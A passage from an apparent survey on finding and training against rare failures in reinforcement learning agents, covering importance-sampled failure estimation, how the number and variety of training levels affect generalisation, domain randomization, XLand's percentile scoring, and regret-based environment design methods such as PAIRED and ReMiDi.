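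Xu and colleagues also changed how failures are counted. A search that starts from old failures can return them unchanged, and earlier evaluations counted these as successes. In one driving experiment, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures on average, of which 33 were exact copies of levels in the training log. Some of the 42 driving failures that Indago found with its genetic algorithm may also have been copies. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only levels that did not match a recorded failure. Because even a tiny change makes a level count as new, they also grouped failures by behaviour, and DreamTest usually covered more groups than its competitors.

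DreamTest improves the search for failures, but its scores are meant to rank levels, not to give probabilities, so researchers still need importance weights to estimate a failure rate. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a learned risk score to choose test conditions for a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. They also tested a physical robot arm with 50 weighted trials and estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. With 50 ordinary random trials, the interval would be roughly 9 points either way.

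*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to rare errors in language models. To prevent extreme weights, it draws a share λ of the tests from the original distribution p, so q(x) is at least λp(x) and no weight can exceed 1/λ. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. These events are rare because of random variation in the model's actions, so they sampled from an altered copy of the model instead of from unusual levels.

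### Failures that the predictor misses

All these predictors learn from agents earlier than the one being tested. If the tested agent fails in ways the earlier ones didn't, the log contains no examples of the new failures, and the predictor may rate the levels that trigger them as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in that case.

In the earlier example, suppose the agent also fails every time on another 0.1% of levels, which the predictor rates as easy, so the true rate is now 0.2%. Of the 1,000 tests, 500 come from the supposedly easy levels, and there is a 60% chance that none of these triggers the new fault. The tester then reports about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If one test triggers the fault, that failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and the estimate jumps to about 0.3%. The average over many repetitions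 is still correct, but a developer usually runs the full set of tests only once.

A method that keeps adjusting q towards the failures it has already found can make this worse. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with only two variables and three separate regions of failure. Adaptive methods can easily miss the third region, which makes the estimated rate wrong.

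The levels an agent fails change during training. Xu and colleagues reran levels from the training logs with the final agents and compared the results with the logged ones. In parking, the final agent passed more than half of the levels recorded as failures, so retesting them would waste tests but not hide any failures. Changes in the other direction are more dangerous. Of 5,162 driving levels, the final agent failed 291 that an earlier version had passed, and these made up over 40% of all the levels it failed. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since they ran each level only once and the simulator is partly random. Even so, a tester who looked only at recorded failures would have missed many of the levels the final agent fails.

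A predictor can remain useful despite some of this change, because a level that an agent has learned to solve may still resemble one that it can't. Biagiola and Tonella tested this by training agents on easier levels until they could handle nearly all the levels they had once failed. Replaying the old failures then exposed only one or two failures per 100 levels. When Indago started from random levels and learned from near misses as well as failures, it found 3 failures per 100 levels in parking, 12 on the humanoid, and 10 in driving. Near misses included episodes in which the car took a long time to park or the robot almost fell.

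Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the predictor as a safeguard. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses their estimate of the failure rate, and otherwise the predictor's. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. If the predictor misses failures, the safeguard helps only when those failures are common enough for the random tests to find.

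A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests, 500 drawn from the original level distribution and 500 from levels the predictor rates as risky. The first 500 show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. The other 500 are good evidence that the agent has overcome the weaknesses recorded in its training log, but they can't rule out a new one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 110,000 without relying on the predictor, the tester would need about 330,000 episodes from the original distribution with no failures.

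## How does the range of training levels affect what an agent can handle?

An agent that trains for the average return gains little from learning to handle rare levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that one kind of level makes up a share q of training. Let A be the agent's average return on all other levels and B its average return on the rare kind. Then

V(π;Λ) = (1 − q)·A + q·B.

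Since B lies between 0 and 1, even total failure on the rare kind lowers the average by at most q. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 mazes were unsolved, so q = 0.1%.

Solving the rare levels may also make the agent slightly worse elsewhere. Suppose a habit of checking every side passage would solve the ten mazes but lower the average return on the other 9,990 by c. The overall average improves only if c is below q/(1 − q), which is about 0.1%. If c is larger, training will push the agent to drop the habit, and it will fail the ten mazes every time. Because rare levels affect the average so little, training can also leave an agent with a proxy goal that differs from the intended one only on those levels.

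An agent may still do well on rare levels, because what it learned on common mazes may also work on a kind it has hardly ever met. Whether it does depends on how many distinct levels the agent trains on, how much they differ, and how often each kind appears. A designer can vary these three separately. For example, a generator can produce a million mazes that all have the goal in the north, or ten that have little in common, and it can draw one of those ten 99% of the time.

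### How many levels does an agent need?

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes containing good objects to collect and bad ones to avoid. The highest possible reward in any maze was 2.1, and agents reached it on their training mazes regardless of how many they trained on. On new mazes of the simplest type, the best agents earned −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. An agent that failed in new mazes could therefore have the same training score as one that had learned the task.

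To test how much an agent can memorise, the researchers gave each object in a training maze a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, and kept the result fixed for that maze. This meant no general rule could separate good objects from bad ones. Agents still earned a reward of 2.0 on 1,000 training mazes, but −0.1 on new ones.

Adding randomness to the training mazes didn't reveal which agents had memorised them. Zhang and colleagues started agents in random places and made them repeat their previous action a quarter of the time, but agents that did badly in new mazes still scored well in the training mazes.

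*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* trained agents on up to 1,000 3D mazes and tested them on 100 others. Average reward in the new mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but didn't rise significantly further at 500 or 1,000. The agents had learned to explore but not to use what they found. In a new maze, they took about as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time.

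The researchers also put agents trained on 1,000 mazes into a simple square loop with two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because the maze generator normally makes mazes without loops. The agents had probably never had a choice of routes, and more mazes from the same generator would not have given them one.

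Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs before its test score matches its training score. In their game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. They also tested agents on random mazes 3 to 25 squares wide, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine area around it. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

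| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Agents needed about 16,000 levels in CoinRun and about 128,000 in the mazes, so the number required depends on the task. The network also matters, since a smaller one solved only 90% of new CoinRun levels even after training on unlimited levels. Even the better network failed in about 1.7% of CoinRun episodes, and the average doesn't show whether those failures were spread across many levels or came from a few that the agent never solved.

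The same group then built Procgen, a set of 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Closing the gap between scores on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels themselves. The researchers attribute this to easy levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

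The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent moved on only after finishing the current level. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### How the choice of levels affects memorisation

An agent can memorise its training levels only if it can tell them apart. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, tested whether Procgen agents could distinguish the 200 levels they had trained on. They used a simple classifier to identify the level from the agent's internal representation of one observation. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

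The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on new ones. Garcin and colleagues use a known upper bound on it:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I / |L|).

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. I, the mutual information between the policy and the levels, measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. If I stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. A designer can also lower the bound by making the agent rely less on recognising levels.

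One way to do this is to change how often each level appears. During training, the agent also learns to predict its future return. Garcin and colleagues drew levels more often when these predictions were poor, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 35%. They argue that accurate predictions are a sign of memorisation, because two levels can look identical at the start but lead to different returns, and an agent can predict both perfectly only if it recognises each level. Drawing well-predicted levels less often therefore slows memorisation. This reduced the generalisation gap overall, although in 3 of the 16 games it did no better on new levels than drawing all levels equally often.

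Garcin and colleagues also trained agents with a strategy that favoured the levels the classifier was worst at recognising. The classifier's accuracy fell to 19%, and the generalisation gap was the smallest of all the strategies they compared. But these agents also scored worst on new levels, because they had learned less in training. A small gap is therefore not a useful goal on its own, since an agent that fails on every level has a gap of zero.

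DRED, the method that gives the paper its name, also adds levels to the training set, using a generative model trained on the starting levels. In a grid navigation task, this produced 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels. The generated levels have to resemble the ones the agent will face. An earlier version of the work, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, 2023), describes over-generalisation as a second way to fail besides overfitting, and guards against it by keeping generated levels close to the distribution of interest.

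### Variety counts for more than number

Two studies from late 2026 separate the effect of the variety of training levels from the effect of their number. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as agents that use tools, for example to fix bugs in a software repository. They kept the number of training environments at 64 and changed only how many repositories these came from. The agent solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen when it trained on 64 variants of one repository, and 26.1% when it trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories.

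He and colleagues also measured how fast performance improves as each kind of data grows. They define the loss as −log p, where p is the success rate, and fit the curve

loss = K·D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the amount of one kind of data, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that remains however much of that data is added. A larger α means faster improvement. The last column of the table follows from α, because each doubling of D multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−α).

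| What is added | α | Cut in removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds, such as repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools or rules within the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content only, such as another bug in the same repository | 0.07 | 5% |

Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, because a new CoinRun seed builds a different layout with different obstacles, which adds much more variety than another bug in a familiar repository.

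The formula also implies diminishing returns. Going from 10 worlds to 20 cuts the removable loss by 26%, but the next 26% cut takes another 20 worlds, and the one after that takes 40. A survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), likewise calls the shrinking benefit of merely adding more varied environments a key challenge.

Variety in training helps most when it matches the variety the agent will face later. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a general-purpose robot policy that picked up objects in about 30% of attempts on the training tasks. They trained it further in simulation on between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a household scene. Training on a single task made the policy worse at picking up objects it hadn't trained on. With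 enough tasks, success rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects.

They then varied scenes and objects separately. Training on one object in 16 scenes barely improved the policy's handling of new objects. Training on many objects, each in one scene, improved its handling of both new objects and new scenes. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object often requires a different grip.

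After 144 tasks, the training method with the best average result picked up wine bottles, which were not among the training objects, in only 12% of attempts, far less often than before the extra training. This happened even though the training objects included similar shapes, such as soap dispensers. Another method, which kept the original policy and used a learned score to choose among its proposed actions, succeeded 44% of the time. Both methods used the same training tasks, so a lack of variety in those tasks can't fully explain the failure.

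### Domain randomization and its automatic form

Domain randomization is the simplest way to vary training levels. The designer usually picks a range for each setting, such as friction between half and twice its measured value. If the ranges are wide enough to include a real robot's true values, controlling that robot is like playing another training level for the agent.

Choosing the ranges is difficult. Narrow ranges may exclude real-world conditions, but wide ranges can contain so many hard levels that an untrained agent learns nothing. Wide ranges can also favour an overcautious policy that performs tolerably everywhere.

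*Automatic domain randomization* widens the ranges as the agent improves:

1. Start with a single value for each setting.
2. In some episodes, fix one setting at an end of its range and draw the others at random from theirs.
3. If the agent does well at that end, move the end outwards. If it does badly, move the end inwards.

In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. A standard algorithm chose the moves, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The network trained only in simulation, where settings such as the cube's size and friction varied within ranges. The physical hand completed about 60% of easier scrambles and 20% of the hardest ones. It also kept working in a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, although the simulation had included neither. Wide ranges can therefore help an agent handle some conditions that its designers never simulated.

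Automatic domain randomization adjusts its training ranges to the agent's performance, but it tests settings one at a time and can miss weaknesses that depend on several at once. Suppose an agent fails only when each of five settings is in the worst tenth of its range, which happens in 1 in 100,000 random episodes. When the method fixes one of the five at its worst end, the agent still fails in only 1 in 10,000 episodes, because the other four also have to be unfavourable. These failures hardly change the agent's average performance at that end, so the method keeps widening the range and the weakness remains.

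### XLand and scoring by percentiles

DeepMind's XLand varies the task as well as the surroundings. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues describe it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* as a set of 3D worlds in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the rules of the game. One game might reward a player for holding a yellow sphere, and another for staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent trained on about 700,000 games and then played others that the researchers had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

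Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each proposed task, along with a control policy that acted at random. They used the task for training only if the control did badly and the agent usually did better than the control but rarely got a high score. The thresholds for these conditions changed during training. When the researchers removed only this selection step, performance fell by about 65%.

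XLand's scoring method is meant to reveal failures that an average hides. Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of trained agents achieves on it, so that games with large rewards don't dominate. They then rank the games from worst to best and record the score at each percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile in this range and higher at one or more. They ignore the percentiles above 50 so that an agent can't make up for failing at most games by excelling at a few.

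The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and the researchers found that even a person could not have solved the rest. Earning some reward is an easy standard, since it takes only one rewarded step out of 900. The agent's score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because the comparison agents on the test set were fixed and the new agent could beat them.

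Percentiles can still miss rare failures. In the later stages of training, the researchers chose between agents by their scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. If an agent got even worse at its weakest 5% of games, none of these scores would change. The formula also averages each game over different worlds, so the scores can fail to reveal a terrain where the agent always gets stuck.

### Random walls rarely make a maze

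Some kinds of level are so rare that an agent will almost never meet them in random training. One example is a true maze, which has exactly one route between any two cells. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places where a wall can separate two neighbouring cells, so there are 2¹⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, possible layouts. About 5.7 × 10⁴² of them are true mazes. If a coin toss decides each wall, only about 1 layout in 270 billion is a true maze, so an agent could train on a billion random layouts and probably never see one.

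Jiang (2023) argues in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that as the number of settings grows, random sampling becomes less likely to produce the levels that would be useful for learning. The randomly generated race tracks in that work have average complexity and few sharp turns, unlike human-designed Formula 1 tracks.

A designer who knows that mazes matter can write a generator for random mazes, as Cobbe and colleagues did, but it produces only the structures the designer thought of. Adding kinds of level also makes each existing kind rarer. Every new setting with two equally likely values halves the share of any particular combination, which by the share-q argument also halves what the agent loses by failing on it.

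Training on a wider range of levels reduces memorisation and helps an agent handle ordinary variations of those levels. It does little to fix a specific weakness, because a fixed distribution doesn't draw the levels that expose the weakness more often when the agent fails on them. To give those levels more weight, the training method has to choose levels based on the agent's performance, for example its regret.

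## What should an adversary that designs training levels maximise?

In most cases the adversary should maximise regret. An adversary that minimises return will produce levels that no agent can solve, unless the designer limits it to small changes. Random selection does not target the agent's weaknesses. But regret is hard to measure, and an agent whose worst-case regret is as low as possible can still do badly on many levels.

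### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

A designer who knows how often each level will occur after training can maximise the average return over that distribution. Dennis and colleagues accept that their methods may be unnecessary in such cases, for example in games. For a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes, nobody knows the probabilities. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, and three of their rules for it correspond to ways of choosing training levels.

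A developer who follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all levels as equally likely, so they draw levels uniformly at random and prefer the policy with the highest average return. Under Wald's maximin rule, only a policy's worst outcome matters, so the adversary picks the level with the lowest return. Savage's minimax regret rule is based on regret, the gap between an outcome and the best one available in the same circumstances, so the adversary picks the level with the highest regret.

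Suppose there are only three levels. Levels A and B can each yield a return of 1, and level C is unsolvable.

| | A | B | C | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Policy X | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.3 |

X has the higher uniform average, because its perfect score on A outweighs its weakness on B. The two policies tie under maximin, because the adversary picks C, where both score 0. Y is better under minimax regret, because its return is never more than 0.3 below the best achievable, whereas X falls 0.5 short on B.

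Another weakness of the uniform rule is that it depends on how the designer describes the settings. If friction ranges from 0.1 to 1 and the designer draws it uniformly, about 11% of levels have friction below 0.2. If the designer draws the logarithm of friction uniformly instead, the share is 30%. Both choices look neutral, but they train the agent on different mixes of levels. The other two rules don't have this problem because they depend only on which levels are possible.

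Dennis and colleagues prove that the link between decision rules and adversaries goes well beyond these three. Their result covers any ranking that never places a policy below another when its worst result beats the other's best. For each such ranking, in a finite environment and with a minor condition on ties, there is an adversary that reproduces it when each policy is scored by its average return on the levels the adversary picks for it. Choosing what the adversary should maximise therefore amounts to choosing what counts as a good policy.

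### Unsolvable levels

During training, level C does more harm than a tie between two policies. An adversary that minimises return can present C in every episode, and the agent then learns nothing.

One remedy is to filter out unsolvable levels. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both levels and policies as Python programs, for mazes, navigation around obstacles, and simulated driving. In each round, the model generates several variants of the latest level, and the system keeps the one with the lowest success rate. It measures this rate on a weighted mixture of all the policies so far. The weights maximise the mixture's success on the existing level where it does worst, so that new policies don't displace skills the old ones had. Because the adversary minimises return, the researchers needed handwritten checks that the mazes were solvable. They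 suggest that future work could use regret to avoid unsolvable levels.

Unsolvable mazes can be filtered out because a path search shows whether a maze can be solved, but most tasks have no such test. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) treat a level as unsolvable if the agent has never solved it, and give it a score of zero. This takes little compute, but it also discards solvable levels on which the agent always fails, such as the simple mazes that DeepMind's researchers found.

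Even if a filter removed every unsolvable maze, an adversary that minimises the agent's return would still favour mazes with very long routes, where a perfect agent would also get a low return. Maximising regret, the gap between a perfect agent's return and the trained agent's return, gives the adversary little reason to choose either kind of maze.

### When minimising return makes sense

Minimising return is reasonable when the adversary can make only limited changes. Researchers study this case under the name of robust Markov decision processes. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of an environment, made up of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In the robust version, the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities P exactly, only that they lie in some *uncertainty set* 𝒫. Grand-Clément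 (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states the aim as finding the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

where R is the expected return.

Suppose test drives show that a robot's wheels slip on about 5% of its moves, and the designer is confident that the true rate is between 3% and 8%. The adversary can choose 8%, but it can't wall off the goal. The best achievable return is nearly the same across this range, so the level with the lowest return is also roughly the one with the highest regret. In the earlier example, removing level C leaves two levels that can each yield 1, and maximin selects Y, as minimax regret does.

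*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. Robust Markov decision processes usually deal with errors in estimating one environment, while unsupervised environment design deals with extreme uncertainty about which environment the agent will face.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much an agent can gain from memory when the adversary's choice stays fixed. In terms of doors, the agent has to choose between two of them at every second step. The adversary decides before the episode starts which door gives a reward of 1 and which gives nothing. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of 24.9 when γ = 0.99. With memory, it can toss a coin once, see the result, and pick the right door from then on, which raises the guaranteed return to 49.3. The walls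 of a maze also stay in place during an episode, so an agent that remembers what it has seen can be robust to many more mazes than one that doesn't.

Finding the worst case can be hard even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément describes an environment where only one state gives a reward and the adversary delays the agent's return to it. The longest delay requires a tour that visits every other state exactly once, and deciding whether a network contains such a tour is known to be computationally hard. Dynamic programming can find the worst case efficiently, state by state, if the set of environments available to the adversary is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of the others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, this works only for rectangular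 sets, where the adversary's choices are independent either across states or across pairs of a state and an action.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that rectangular sets can be too pessimistic, because the same underlying factors often affect many states at once. A rectangular adversary could make the floor slippery wherever the robot brakes and sticky wherever it accelerates, even if the real floor has the same friction everywhere. A level fixes friction for the whole environment, so a set of levels is usually not rectangular and the exact methods don't apply. Developers instead have to search for bad levels or train an adversary to produce them.

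### How PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent

An adversary that maximises regret needs to know the best achievable return, which is unknown in most tasks. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with the return of a second agent. Their method is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, and it trains three neural networks at once. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants to use. The *antagonist* is another agent that attempts the same levels, and the *level designer* builds them. In the maze experiments, each round of training has four steps:

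1. The designer places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several runs through the finished maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

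The designer earns nothing if the goal is walled off, because both agents get 0, or if both agents solve the maze equally well. It earns a reward only when the antagonist scores higher than the protagonist, which requires a maze that can be solved.

Maximising regret also leads the designer to start with easy mazes. If the protagonist never reaches the goal, the estimated regret equals the antagonist's return, which is higher for shorter routes because of discounting. Estimated regret is therefore highest in the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the designer has to build a harder one.

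### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every achievable return counts clearly as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, with F_max below S_min.
- The spread of returns within each class is smaller than the gap between the classes, S_min − F_max.
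- Some single policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof starts from the policy in the last condition, whose regret is below the gap on every level. Its regret is at most S_max − S_min on a solvable level, where it succeeds, and at most F_max − F_min on an unsolvable level, where every policy fails. A minimax regret policy's maximum regret is no greater than this policy's, so it is also below the gap. Failing a solvable level would give a regret of at least the gap, so a minimax regret policy must succeed on every solvable level.

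The other two rules offer no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, returns of 75 to 100 count as success and returns of −1 to 0 as failure. One policy scores 75 on all five levels. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, for an average of 80. The uniform average therefore selects a policy that fails on one level over the policy that succeeds on all five. In another example, with two levels, one policy scores 0 on both, and a second scores 100 on the first level and −1 on the other, where success is impossible. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher, even though it never succeeds.

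The reward in PAIRED's maze experiments breaks the spread condition. A successful run earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and a failure earns 0. Rewards for success can differ by almost 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a minimax regret policy that gives up on long mazes, where little reward is available. A smaller bonus for speed would solve this. If failure earns 0, the condition holds as long as the fastest success is worth less than twice the slowest. The designer would still earn more from easy mazes than from hard ones.

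By a second theorem, PAIRED produces a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The three networks must reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where none can increase its reward by changing only its own behaviour. The designer and the antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing together. These two then act as a single opponent whose gain is the protagonist's loss, and the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible.

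The requirement about the designer and antagonist changing together excludes an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. Suppose the designer always builds the same easy maze, both agents solve it perfectly, and neither can solve any other. The designer gains nothing by building a harder maze, since both agents would fail it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve one, since the designer never builds it. They would gain only by changing together. Jiang acknowledges that equilibria like this exist, but reports that random differences between the agents and noise in the design process appear to prevent them in practice.

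Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Training may also never converge to an equilibrium, even though, as Beukman and colleagues note, one always exists in a finite game.

### PAIRED against random and return-minimising training

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random obstacle placement and with a return-minimising adversary, which used the same designer but no antagonist. They tested the protagonists in mazes not used in training. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at a harder one called Maze. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never solved either maze. These percentages are rough, because each comes from five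 training runs with ten attempts each. All three methods did well on an almost empty grid.

The training levels help explain the difference. Under PAIRED, the shortest route to the goal grew longer during training, and so did the longest routes the agent could complete. Under the other two methods, the routes that agents could complete stayed much shorter. The PAIRED designer was not instructed to build mazes, but its levels contained walls and corridors that looked like parts of a maze from the agent's limited viewpoint.

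In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the limit on the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's. After they removed the limit, the return-minimising adversary made hopping impossible, and the agent's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible without a limit. When the researchers later changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED agent coped better. A return-minimising adversary with a well-chosen limit might have produced a good agent, but the designer would have had to find that limit by hand.

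### Why PAIRED is difficult to train

The accuracy of the estimated regret depends on how good the antagonist is. As with the reference teams in the football study, the gap in average returns is only a lower bound on the true regret, and a maze that neither agent solves has an estimated regret of zero. PAIRED's two agents are likely to share weaknesses because they learn with the same algorithm on the same levels, so the method could miss the failures that are most common among agents of the same kind.

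Training three networks together is also unstable, because each one faces opponents that keep changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways this training fails.

The designer can get stuck on a narrow range of levels. It has to make a long series of choices (more than 169 settings in the researchers' mazes) before it receives a single reward, and that reward gives little information about which choices mattered. In their experiments, PAIRED's mazes became sparser as training went on.

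The protagonist can also fall permanently behind. In a car-racing game, the designer began with tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. The tracks became simpler over time because even an easy track produced high regret. After five million steps, the protagonist had learned nothing useful from these tracks and still couldn't drive ones that the antagonist found easy.

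The researchers tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the designer for varying its levels and the agents for varying their actions. Behavioural cloning adds a penalty when the protagonist's action probabilities differ from the antagonist's, so that the weaker agent copies the stronger one. The table shows the average success rate on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with 25 obstacles.

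| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With cloning | 18% |
| With an entropy bonus | 45% |
| With an entropy bonus and cloning | 59% |
| With an entropy bonus and cloning in both directions | 39% |
| Replay of high-regret random levels | 64% |

Having the protagonist copy the antagonist helped only when combined with the entropy bonus. In mazes, results got worse when the antagonist also copied the protagonist, perhaps because the method depends on a difference between the two agents. But in car racing, copying in both directions with an entropy bonus gave the best result, ahead of replay. A developer would therefore have to tune these remedies for each task.

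Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned designer with random edits to existing levels, while still scoring levels by the gap between the two agents. On a simulated two-legged walker, this worked better than the original PAIRED but worse than a leading method that also edits levels but uses a single agent. In mazes, it did worse than just adding the entropy bonus.

Learned designers still usually perform worse than methods that store and replay high-regret levels, according to Mead and colleagues. They argue that replay will struggle in larger environments because it relies on random generation to produce useful levels. In their example, a maze contains a key and a locked door, but the agent needs the key only if the door blocks every route to the goal, which is rare in random mazes.

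DEGen builds the level while the agent explores it. The designer fills in each part only when the agent is about to see it, so it doesn't generate parts that the agent never sees. Its reward for each part depends on what happens next, which gives it feedback throughout the episode. With a new estimate of regret, DEGen matched or beat replay in small environments and did substantially better in large ones. One drawback is that the level depends on the route the agent takes. In principle, the designer could keep placing the goal wherever the agent hasn't yet looked, so that any search strategy, however sensible, would do badly.

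### When the largest regret cannot be lowered

A weakness of minimax regret is that some regret can remain however long the agent trains. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The best the agent can do is toss a coin, for an average return of 0. A policy designed for either maze alone would earn 1 there, so the agent's regret stays at 1 in both mazes.

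Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these is never more than 0.9, so the adversary always prefers the T-mazes. An agent that solves every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret, 1, as an agent that solves none. Both have minimax regret policies, so the rule doesn't favour the better one. At equilibrium, the adversary presents each T-maze half the time and never presents an ordinary maze, so the agent stops improving. The success theorem doesn't help, because no single policy succeeds on both T-mazes.

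The researchers' solution is to apply the rule repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, where a situation means everything the agent has seen and done so far.
3. Remove those levels and find the policy with the smallest largest regret on the rest, changing its behaviour only in other situations.
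4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the agent learns in the first round to turn left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes. In the second, it trains on ordinary mazes, which it can recognise because they look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels already used and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. They call the final result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

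Their practical version, ReMiDi, keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each round and rejects levels that the agent couldn't distinguish from those in earlier stores. The researchers compared it with two other methods, one that replays the levels with the highest regret, calculated exactly, and one that replays the levels with the lowest return.

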